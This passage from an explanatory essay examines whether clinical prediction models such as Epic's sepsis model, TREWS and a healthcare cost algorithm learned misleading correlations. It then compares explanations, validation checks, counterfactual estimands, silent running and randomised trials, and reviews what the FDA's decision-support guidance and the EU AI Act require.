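Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score before the cut-off. If they counted the whole stay, this patient's score would be 25. If they stopped when she met the definition, it would be 9, which still counts as a success because it is above 6 and came 25 minutes before she met the definition. But her doctor would already have suspected the condition by the time of the alert. If they stopped at his first order, her score would be 4 and the model would have missed her.

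The real results show the same pattern.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly the same rate as among patients chosen at random.

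*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion rather than physiology. The evidence for this is good but less decisive than it appears, because cutting off the data earlier also gives the model less information. The records of patients with sepsis contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the definition of sepsis.

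To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened even if it had not used orders.

The length of the stays may also have contributed. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. The researchers appear to have used the highest score from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, which would have given those patients much more time to receive a stray high score. This would lower any model's AUROC.

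The remaining evidence does suggest that the Epic model relied on what doctors did. Its AUROC fell further than the comparison model's. When the researchers tested each kind of order separately, the Epic model's AUROC fell most, to 0.53, if they used only scores from before the blood culture was ordered. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. Deleting the orders from a patient's record and measuring how much her score changes would be a more direct test, but Kamran and colleagues did not report doing this.

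### How Epic changed the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's that it had started work on the new version in February 2021, a few months before the critical Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

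The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. It is harder to interpret than the logistic regression it replaced, but it predicts better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Across the health systems, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

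Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over 198,494 visits. The AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or for intravenous antibiotics.

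Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, but its AUROC fell to 0.75 when they cut off the data at the first lactate order. Another measure, which depends partly on how common sepsis is among the patients tested, rose. The cut-off may have changed the mix of patients as well as the information available to the model, so the lower AUROC isn't clear evidence of a shortcut. However, the inputs still include medications and procedures, which record staff decisions.

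Sepsis-3 also depends on what doctors do. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, patients counted as having sepsis only if they eventually received antibiotics and had blood or another body fluid cultured. Patients whose sepsis nobody suspected are the ones who most need a warning, but they would count as healthy, and a low score from the model would be counted as correct. An earlier cut-off can't fix this because the mistake is in the recorded outcome.

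Alerts can also affect the outcome. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert makes the prediction more likely to come true. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version came into use. The Boston test avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

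Patients may also meet the definition of sepsis only after treatment should have started. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases (*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 2025). On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case in a survey than they would on a busy ward. Even so, a model can predict Sepsis-3 several hours ahead and still identify the patient later than a good doctor would.

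The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff in the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the way performance is calculated can make a sepsis model look much better. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and uses the general version of the model, without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each stay. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, as a doctor would receive them, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm reduced the AUROC further, to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues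 suggest that early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct.

### Whether staff acted and patients benefited

An alert can affect a patient only if staff respond to it. The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, the original model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

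Studies of whether sepsis warnings lead to faster treatment give mixed results. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the first version of the model. But a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, reported more timely antibiotics in the emergency department when doctors and pharmacists received sepsis warnings. A Healthcare IT News article, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, presents the trial as evidence that such warnings improve care. The trial tested the warnings and the response of doctors and pharmacists together, so it can't show how much the model's predictions contributed.

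Epic has said that its system helped clinicians save thousands of lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that patient outcomes improved. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. They consider the study highly prone to bias. It used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may also record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases.

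Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients in a year and 20 of them die. The next year, with sepsis alerts in use, it records 100 similar patients, 20 of whom die, plus 50 mild cases that it would previously have recorded as ordinary infections, one of whom dies. The death rate has fallen from 20% to 14% (21 of 150), although the alerts haven't saved anyone.

### TREWS and the value of a quick response

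The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University. Researchers studied it at five hospitals in the Baltimore and Washington area from 2018 to 2020. When it sent an alert, a clinician could evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38%.

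The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. TechNewsLit reports that clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of these alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. By these figures, about 14% of that group died, compared with about 18% of the other. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger difference, 4.5 points, among patients whom the system had also flagged as high risk. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which develops the system commercially.

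These results are more encouraging than Epic's, but they don't show that TREWS saved lives. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. As *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes, the response times weren't randomized. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* suggests that a slow response may indicate a small or overwhelmed team, whose patients might do worse with or without an alert. Clinicians may also confirm sepsis faster when the symptoms are typical, and those patients could be easier to treat.

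The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, and the association may well be partly causal, since earlier treatment helps. But they did not vary the explanations that came with alerts, so the study can't show whether explanations helped.

Better evidence is scarce across the field. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine learning alerts measured the alerts' effect on real care. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which randomly assigned groups of patients to different care. When staff had alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. This supports the idea that alerts can change what staff do, but earlier antibiotics do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

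### When a model predicts the wrong thing accurately

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a different kind of deployed model, which American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. To measure need, the developers chose something available for every patient, the cost of their future healthcare.

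Cost depends on how ill people are and how much care they receive. The health system in the study spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill. The model therefore gave Black patients lower scores than White patients with the same health needs, even though race was not one of its inputs. Among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

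This is roughly the reverse of the asthma pattern. A group received too little care, and the model underestimated the group's need because its costs were low.

A faithful explanation would probably not have revealed the problem. The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so an explanation might have listed previous spending, diagnoses and medication, all of which are sensible reasons to expect high costs. The researchers found the fault by comparing the actual health of Black and White patients with the same score. They also showed that training the model on a measure that included health, instead of cost alone, greatly reduced the disparity.

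### Testing the claim of harm link by link

To show that an unnoticed correlation harmed patients and that a better explanation would have protected them, researchers would have to establish that the model relied on a misleading signal, that hospitals used the model, that staff acted on its output, that patients fared worse as a result, and that a better explanation would have prevented the harm. The table shows how much of this the evidence supports for each system.

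| System | Relied on a misleading signal | In use | Staff acted on it | Patients fared worse | A better explanation would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | Probably | Yes | Sometimes | Not shown | Not tested |
| Epic, version 2 | Unclear | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not tested |
| Cost model | Yes, because of its label | Yes | Yes | Unequal access to extra care; health effects not measured | Not tested, but unlikely |
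| TREWS | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Not shown; prompt responses went with lower mortality | Not tested |

None of these cases shows that a correlation learned by a deployed model harmed patients' health. The pneumonia network from the 1990s doesn't either, because the team withheld it before it could affect a patient. The cost model comes closest, because Obermeyer and colleagues documented a disadvantage in a system already in use. But they did not follow the disadvantaged patients to see whether their health suffered.

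The 2026 studies of Epic's second version measured accuracy, and Wong, Currey and colleagues state that theirs was not designed to assess outcomes such as mortality. The AI Incident Database's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) lists the original model as having high error rates on seriously ill patients, but the news report it reproduces doesn't identify anyone the model injured.

A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare. If a patient dies of sepsis after a model gave her a low risk score, her death looks like any other death from sepsis. To attribute it to the model, someone would have to know what the score was, whether staff had seen it and what they would have done without it. Hospitals have little reason to collect this information unless they already suspect the model.

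It is also unclear how much harm Epic's first version could have done. A model that mostly repeats what doctors already suspect may just be useless, but Kamran and colleagues describe several ways it could cause harm. Staff who relied on the model might not watch the 80% of sepsis patients whom it failed to flag before doctors acted. False alarms could also lead to needless antibiotics or draw attention away from sicker patients. These dangers are plausible, but measuring them would require comparing similar patients with and without the model.

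An explanation might not have prevented such harm. If each alert had come with a message that the score was high because the patient had started antibiotics, her doctor could have dismissed it faster. But in the Michigan test, 67% of the patients with sepsis never triggered an alert, so their doctors would have had no message to read.

An explanation might have been more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. Someone who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have asked how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors ordered them. But answering that question required only the model's scores, the times of the doctors' orders and a record of who developed sepsis.

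## Checks before deployment and what regulators require

A hospital deciding whether to buy a model can ask for one its staff can read, an explanation of each prediction, or evidence from tests. Researchers disagree about which matters most, and the choice affects which misleading correlations the hospital is likely to find.

### The dispute over explanations

Rudin (2019) argues for readable models over post hoc explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box for every patient would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of the other 10%.

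Rudin also doubts that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When records consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure, many different models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia and readmission models are consistent with this claim. Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

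A readable model protects patients only if a reader notices the problem. Readers of the pneumonia models missed some suspicious terms for years, and a signal caused by treatment can look normal. Image models are also harder to read, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and show the matches. A radiologist could see that two patches of lung look alike, but not whether the network matched them because of the lung tissue or the scanner's sharpness.

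Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. A heat map shows where the model found something but not what it found, and doctors tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many predictions. But they argue that explanations give false reassurance about single decisions, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard, much as doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works.

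The comparison with drugs is a good argument for testing, but it supports a stricter test than validation on old records. Researchers usually test a new drug by randomly choosing who receives it, whereas a validation study normally leaves everyone's treatment unchanged. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score, a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer that doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Validation can show that such a score predicts survival under past treatment, but not that patients with bad scores can safely go without treatment.

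Validation is also often poor. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled common mistakes with the help of 92 experts and found them widespread in papers on surgical AI. Their examples from other fields include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which its developers validated on a narrow set of cases from one institution, and Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was accurate on past images but had problems in clinics, where pictures were taken under different conditions.

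*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that a post hoc explanation can be approximate and still help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. Developers can also use explanations for debugging. In the audit of COVID-19 models, for example, the auditors used saliency maps to find cues to test.

Explanations may be most useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose a health system refuses a patient extra care because of a low risk score. Validation results show how the model performs on average, but not whether her own record contains a mistake. If the explanation lists "no hospital visits last year" and she had three, she can challenge that specific error. The explanation must be faithful to the model, since otherwise she may spend her appeal correcting an input that barely affected the score. The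 explanation also wouldn't help her if every entry were correct and the problem was how doctors had treated similar patients in the past.

In *From Signals to Causes*, Das and Tan (2026) argue that explanations should be based on a causal model, because saliency maps and feature attributions show which inputs affect a prediction but not why those inputs matter clinically. Under their test, a prediction should change when something relevant to the disease changes, such as smoking, and stay the same when only the scanner changes. This is a useful standard for equipment artefacts, though the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. But their equations have no term for treatment, and the outcome depends only on the disease and chance. A model could meet their conditions by ignoring the scanner completely and still wrongly learn that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

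### Checks that need no explanation

Hospitals and developers can test a model without explaining it. The table shows what each check can be expected to find.

| Check | Treatment-induced signal | Care-process signal | Equipment or site artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of input timing | Usually misses it | Catches inputs that arrive too late | Misses it |
| External validation and subgroup tests | Catch it only where treatment differs | Catch it only where ordering habits differ | Often catch it |
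| Predicting risk under a stated treatment | Corrects for that treatment if the assumptions hold | Misses it | Misses it |
| Silent running | Misses it | Can show whether scores rise before doctors act | Catches it if local equipment changes the model's accuracy |
| Randomised trial of using the model | Can detect the harm | Can detect a lack of benefit | Can detect the harm |

### When each input becomes available

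In a timing review, reviewers list the model's inputs and find out who records each one, why, and when it appears in the record. They then compare that time with when staff will use the prediction. They can't always trust the date on an entry, because a diagnosis code may carry the date of admission even though a clerk entered it after the patient went home. A model trained on such codes would do well on old records, but on a live ward the codes would not exist yet.

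Reviewers also need to ask what must have happened before an entry in a patient's record could exist. A blood culture order means that somebody already suspected an infection, which is why the re-evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model counted only predictions made before such orders. Developers can remove these inputs, but the model may become less accurate because a doctor's suspicion is real information. A model for planning beds can use that information, but a model meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything can't depend on it.

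Asthma would pass a review of whether each input is available when the patient arrives, because most patients with asthma were diagnosed years before they caught pneumonia. For an imaging model, the only listed input might be a single X-ray, and the review would not detect a scanner artefact in the image.

### Other hospitals and smaller groups

External validation works best when the new hospital differs from the old one in whatever makes the signal misleading. The invented hospital from the discussion of untreated risk, for example, sent 90% of its asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care, and 9.7% of them died, compared with 11% of its other patients. If a second hospital treats its patients the same way, its death rates will match the model's predictions and the model will pass.

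Suppose a third hospital sends only 30% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care. With the same death rates of 8% in intensive care and 25% without it, 19.9% of its asthmatic patients die, about twice the rate the model predicts. If asthmatic patients make up a tenth of all patients and the death rate among the others is still 11%, the overall death rate is 11.9% against a predicted 10.9%. A reviewer might dismiss that gap of one percentage point, but would find a gap of about ten points by checking asthmatic patients separately.

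This suggests that validation hospitals should differ in their treatment habits, not just in their scanners or patients. Testing in several countries doesn't help much if they all follow the same guidelines.

A subgroup test at the original hospital would not reveal the problem, because the model's prediction for asthmatic patients is correct there. Subgroup tests are better at finding groups for whom the model predicts badly. They require a record of which patients belong to the group, and enough patients in it. Reinke and colleagues give a similar example from surgery, in which a good average score for a whole video hides poor performance during the two most important phases of the operation.

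### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A more direct approach is to change what the model estimates. For a decision about admission, the quantity to estimate (the estimand) could be:

rₐ(x) = P(Yᵃ = 1 | X = x)

Here X is what doctors know when the patient arrives, a is either "home" or "hospital", and Yᵃ is 1 if the patient would die within 30 days under option a. The expected benefit of admission is r_home(x) − r_hospital(x). To write this down, developers must choose the treatment, the starting point and the time limit. For a statin, they would also have to decide whether "untreated" means not starting the drug today or not taking it at any time in the next ten years.

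An ordinary model estimates an average over the treatments that doctors used to give:

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) × P(A = a | X = x)

A is the treatment the patient received. The last factor describes doctors' past habits, so the model's predictions can become wrong when those habits change, even if the patients and the disease stay the same.

Dyagilev and Saria (2016) studied how treatment hides the severity of an illness. If a very sick patient gets prompt treatment and avoids septic shock, a model trained to predict shock may learn that her early symptoms were harmless. They therefore trained a sepsis severity score on comparisons between pairs of patient states. An expert may find it hard to put a number on a patient's illness but easy to judge which of two states is worse. In simulations, this score was more robust to changes in treatment than scores trained on later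 outcomes. It ranks patients by severity but doesn't estimate their risk without treatment.

*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) presents a model that predicts how a patient's measurements would change under a chosen series of treatments. The paper compares it with an ordinary model on simulated patients whose doctors followed different treatment policies. When the policy in the training data changed, the ordinary model gave the same patients different risks and sometimes ranked them differently, while the new model's predictions hardly changed. But in another simulation, where doctors' choices depended on information missing from the data, the new model became unreliable too.

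Such models are also hard to validate, because nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. In *Prediction Under Interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2024) validate them by giving more weight to patients who happened to receive the treatment option being evaluated, which may be no treatment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 asthmatic patients missed intensive care by chance and 25 of them died. Each had a 10% chance of missing it, so each counts as ten people, which gives an estimated 250 deaths per 1,000 without intensive care. If only ten patients had missed it, each would count as 100, and one extra death would raise the estimate by ten percentage points.

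All of this depends on the assumptions about confounding, overlap and consistency. Tjandra and colleagues describe other errors. If a model takes the treatment as one of many inputs, techniques that keep the model simple can shrink the treatment's estimated effect until an effective treatment seems to do almost nothing. Developers can also hide part of the benefit by including measurements taken after treatment began, such as an oxygen level that intensive care has already improved.

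As a partial check, they suggest inventing a treatment that has no effect and running the same analysis on it. If the method finds an effect, something is wrong. A method can pass this check and still misestimate the effect of a real treatment, so they recommend treating results from observational records as hypotheses to test in trials.

### Silent running

In silent running, a hospital runs the model on current patients but doesn't show staff the scores. This reveals faults that old records can hide, such as laboratory results that arrive late, a field with a different meaning at this hospital, or a flood of alerts at the planned threshold. The hospital can also compare when each warning came with when doctors acted. The Boston test of Epic's second sepsis model used this design.

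Hiding the scores from staff during the test keeps the predictions from becoming self-fulfilling, but it also means the hospital can't learn what will happen once people follow them. Asthmatic patients would continue to receive intensive care and usually survive, so the misleading prediction of low risk would look correct. Silent running also can't show whether staff will ignore the alerts or trust them too much.

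### Randomised trials of using a model

A randomised trial can detect harm even if nobody knows which signal is misleading. Researchers randomly assign patients, doctors or wards to work with or without the model, then compare what happens to the patients. Reinke and colleagues give the example of software that helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy. Its developers had validated it by showing improved detection. But in a randomised trial in ordinary clinics, the software did not help doctors find more adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer, while irrelevant findings increased and procedures took longer.

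A trial can still miss harm to a small group. Suppose researchers split 4,000 patients at the invented hospital evenly between usual care and the policy of sending home anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. They would expect about 217 deaths under usual care and 248 under the policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 200 asthmatic patients in each group, they would expect about 19 deaths under usual care and 50 under the policy, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to produce.

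The researchers don't need to think of analysing asthma separately. They could calculate the model's score for everyone, keep it hidden in the usual-care group, and compare only patients with scores below 10%, whose treatment the policy would change. In a real trial, doctors would probably overrule some predictions, and an independent committee could stop the trial if too many patients were dying.

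Trials are slow and expensive, and a result from one hospital may not apply to another where staff respond differently.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device because the law expects a professional to be able to check it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on this exemption, issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions come from a 2016 law, and software must meet all of them:

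1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition means that models which read X-rays or photographs of skin are devices however well they explain themselves.

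To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the method, the data and the validation results. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient and show how its logic applied to that patient. Developers may use other approaches, and the model can be complex or proprietary. In one of the guidance's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion because the doctor can't tell which inputs it used, which variables mattered most or whether the developers had tested it on independent data.

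Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The guidance classifies a sepsis alarm as a device partly for this reason. It also warns that automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice or miss something because no alert appeared, especially under time pressure. At a public meeting in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that urgency now counts only under the fourth condition and no longer under the third.

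For exempt software, this system relies heavily on clinicians to notice flaws. The FDA's recommendations make that easier, since a doctor who knows the inputs and the test results can ask better questions. But the Michigan trial of biased pneumonia advice gives little reason to assume clinicians will notice even an odd explanation. The FDA also recommends describing the data by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, disease and collection site, but it doesn't specifically ask how doctors had treated the patients.

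That omission matters for one of the FDA's examples. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the software meets the other conditions. Such a model could have the same problem as QRISK3. A doctor could review every input and validation result and still mistake the prediction for the patient's risk without a statin.

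Software that fails the test counts as a device, so the manufacturer may have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it. The FDA's review relies less on the individual clinician, but one common route requires only evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers can often provide this without a trial of patient outcomes.

The FDA is also considering how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper sets no new requirements. Earlier that year, the agency gave priority status, which is not approval, to two systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. A fluent draft can mislead a radiologist in much the same way as a plausible explanation, so the safety of these systems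 may depend partly on how often radiologists catch a wrong sentence.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that include the system's accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. The article does not impose a general duty to explain every prediction or to use an intelligible model.

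Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible for it must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The article relies on people noticing flaws even more explicitly than the American test does. But a doctor who has the authority to override a prediction may see no reason to, because the prediction doesn't show the effect of past treatment.

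Other duties don't depend on the doctor. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A careful provider could record among those assumptions that the death rates reflect intensive care. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 72 requires monitoring after sale. But none of these articles specifically requires an estimate of untreated risk or a randomised trial. Monitoring that tracks only accuracy could also miss a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

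The EU AI Act gives patients a limited right to an explanation. Article 86 covers certain decisions in the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, but not medical devices in general.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III. The original date for medical devices was 2 August 2027. Meanwhile, manufacturers must still follow the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence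 of safety and performance.

The arrangement could change again before 2028, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for this software (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). Systems already on the market by the deadline will have to meet the new requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and the regulation does not define "substantial" (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). A model that a hospital buys in July 2028 could therefore stay in use for years without having to meet Articles 13 and 14, although the original Act set a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.
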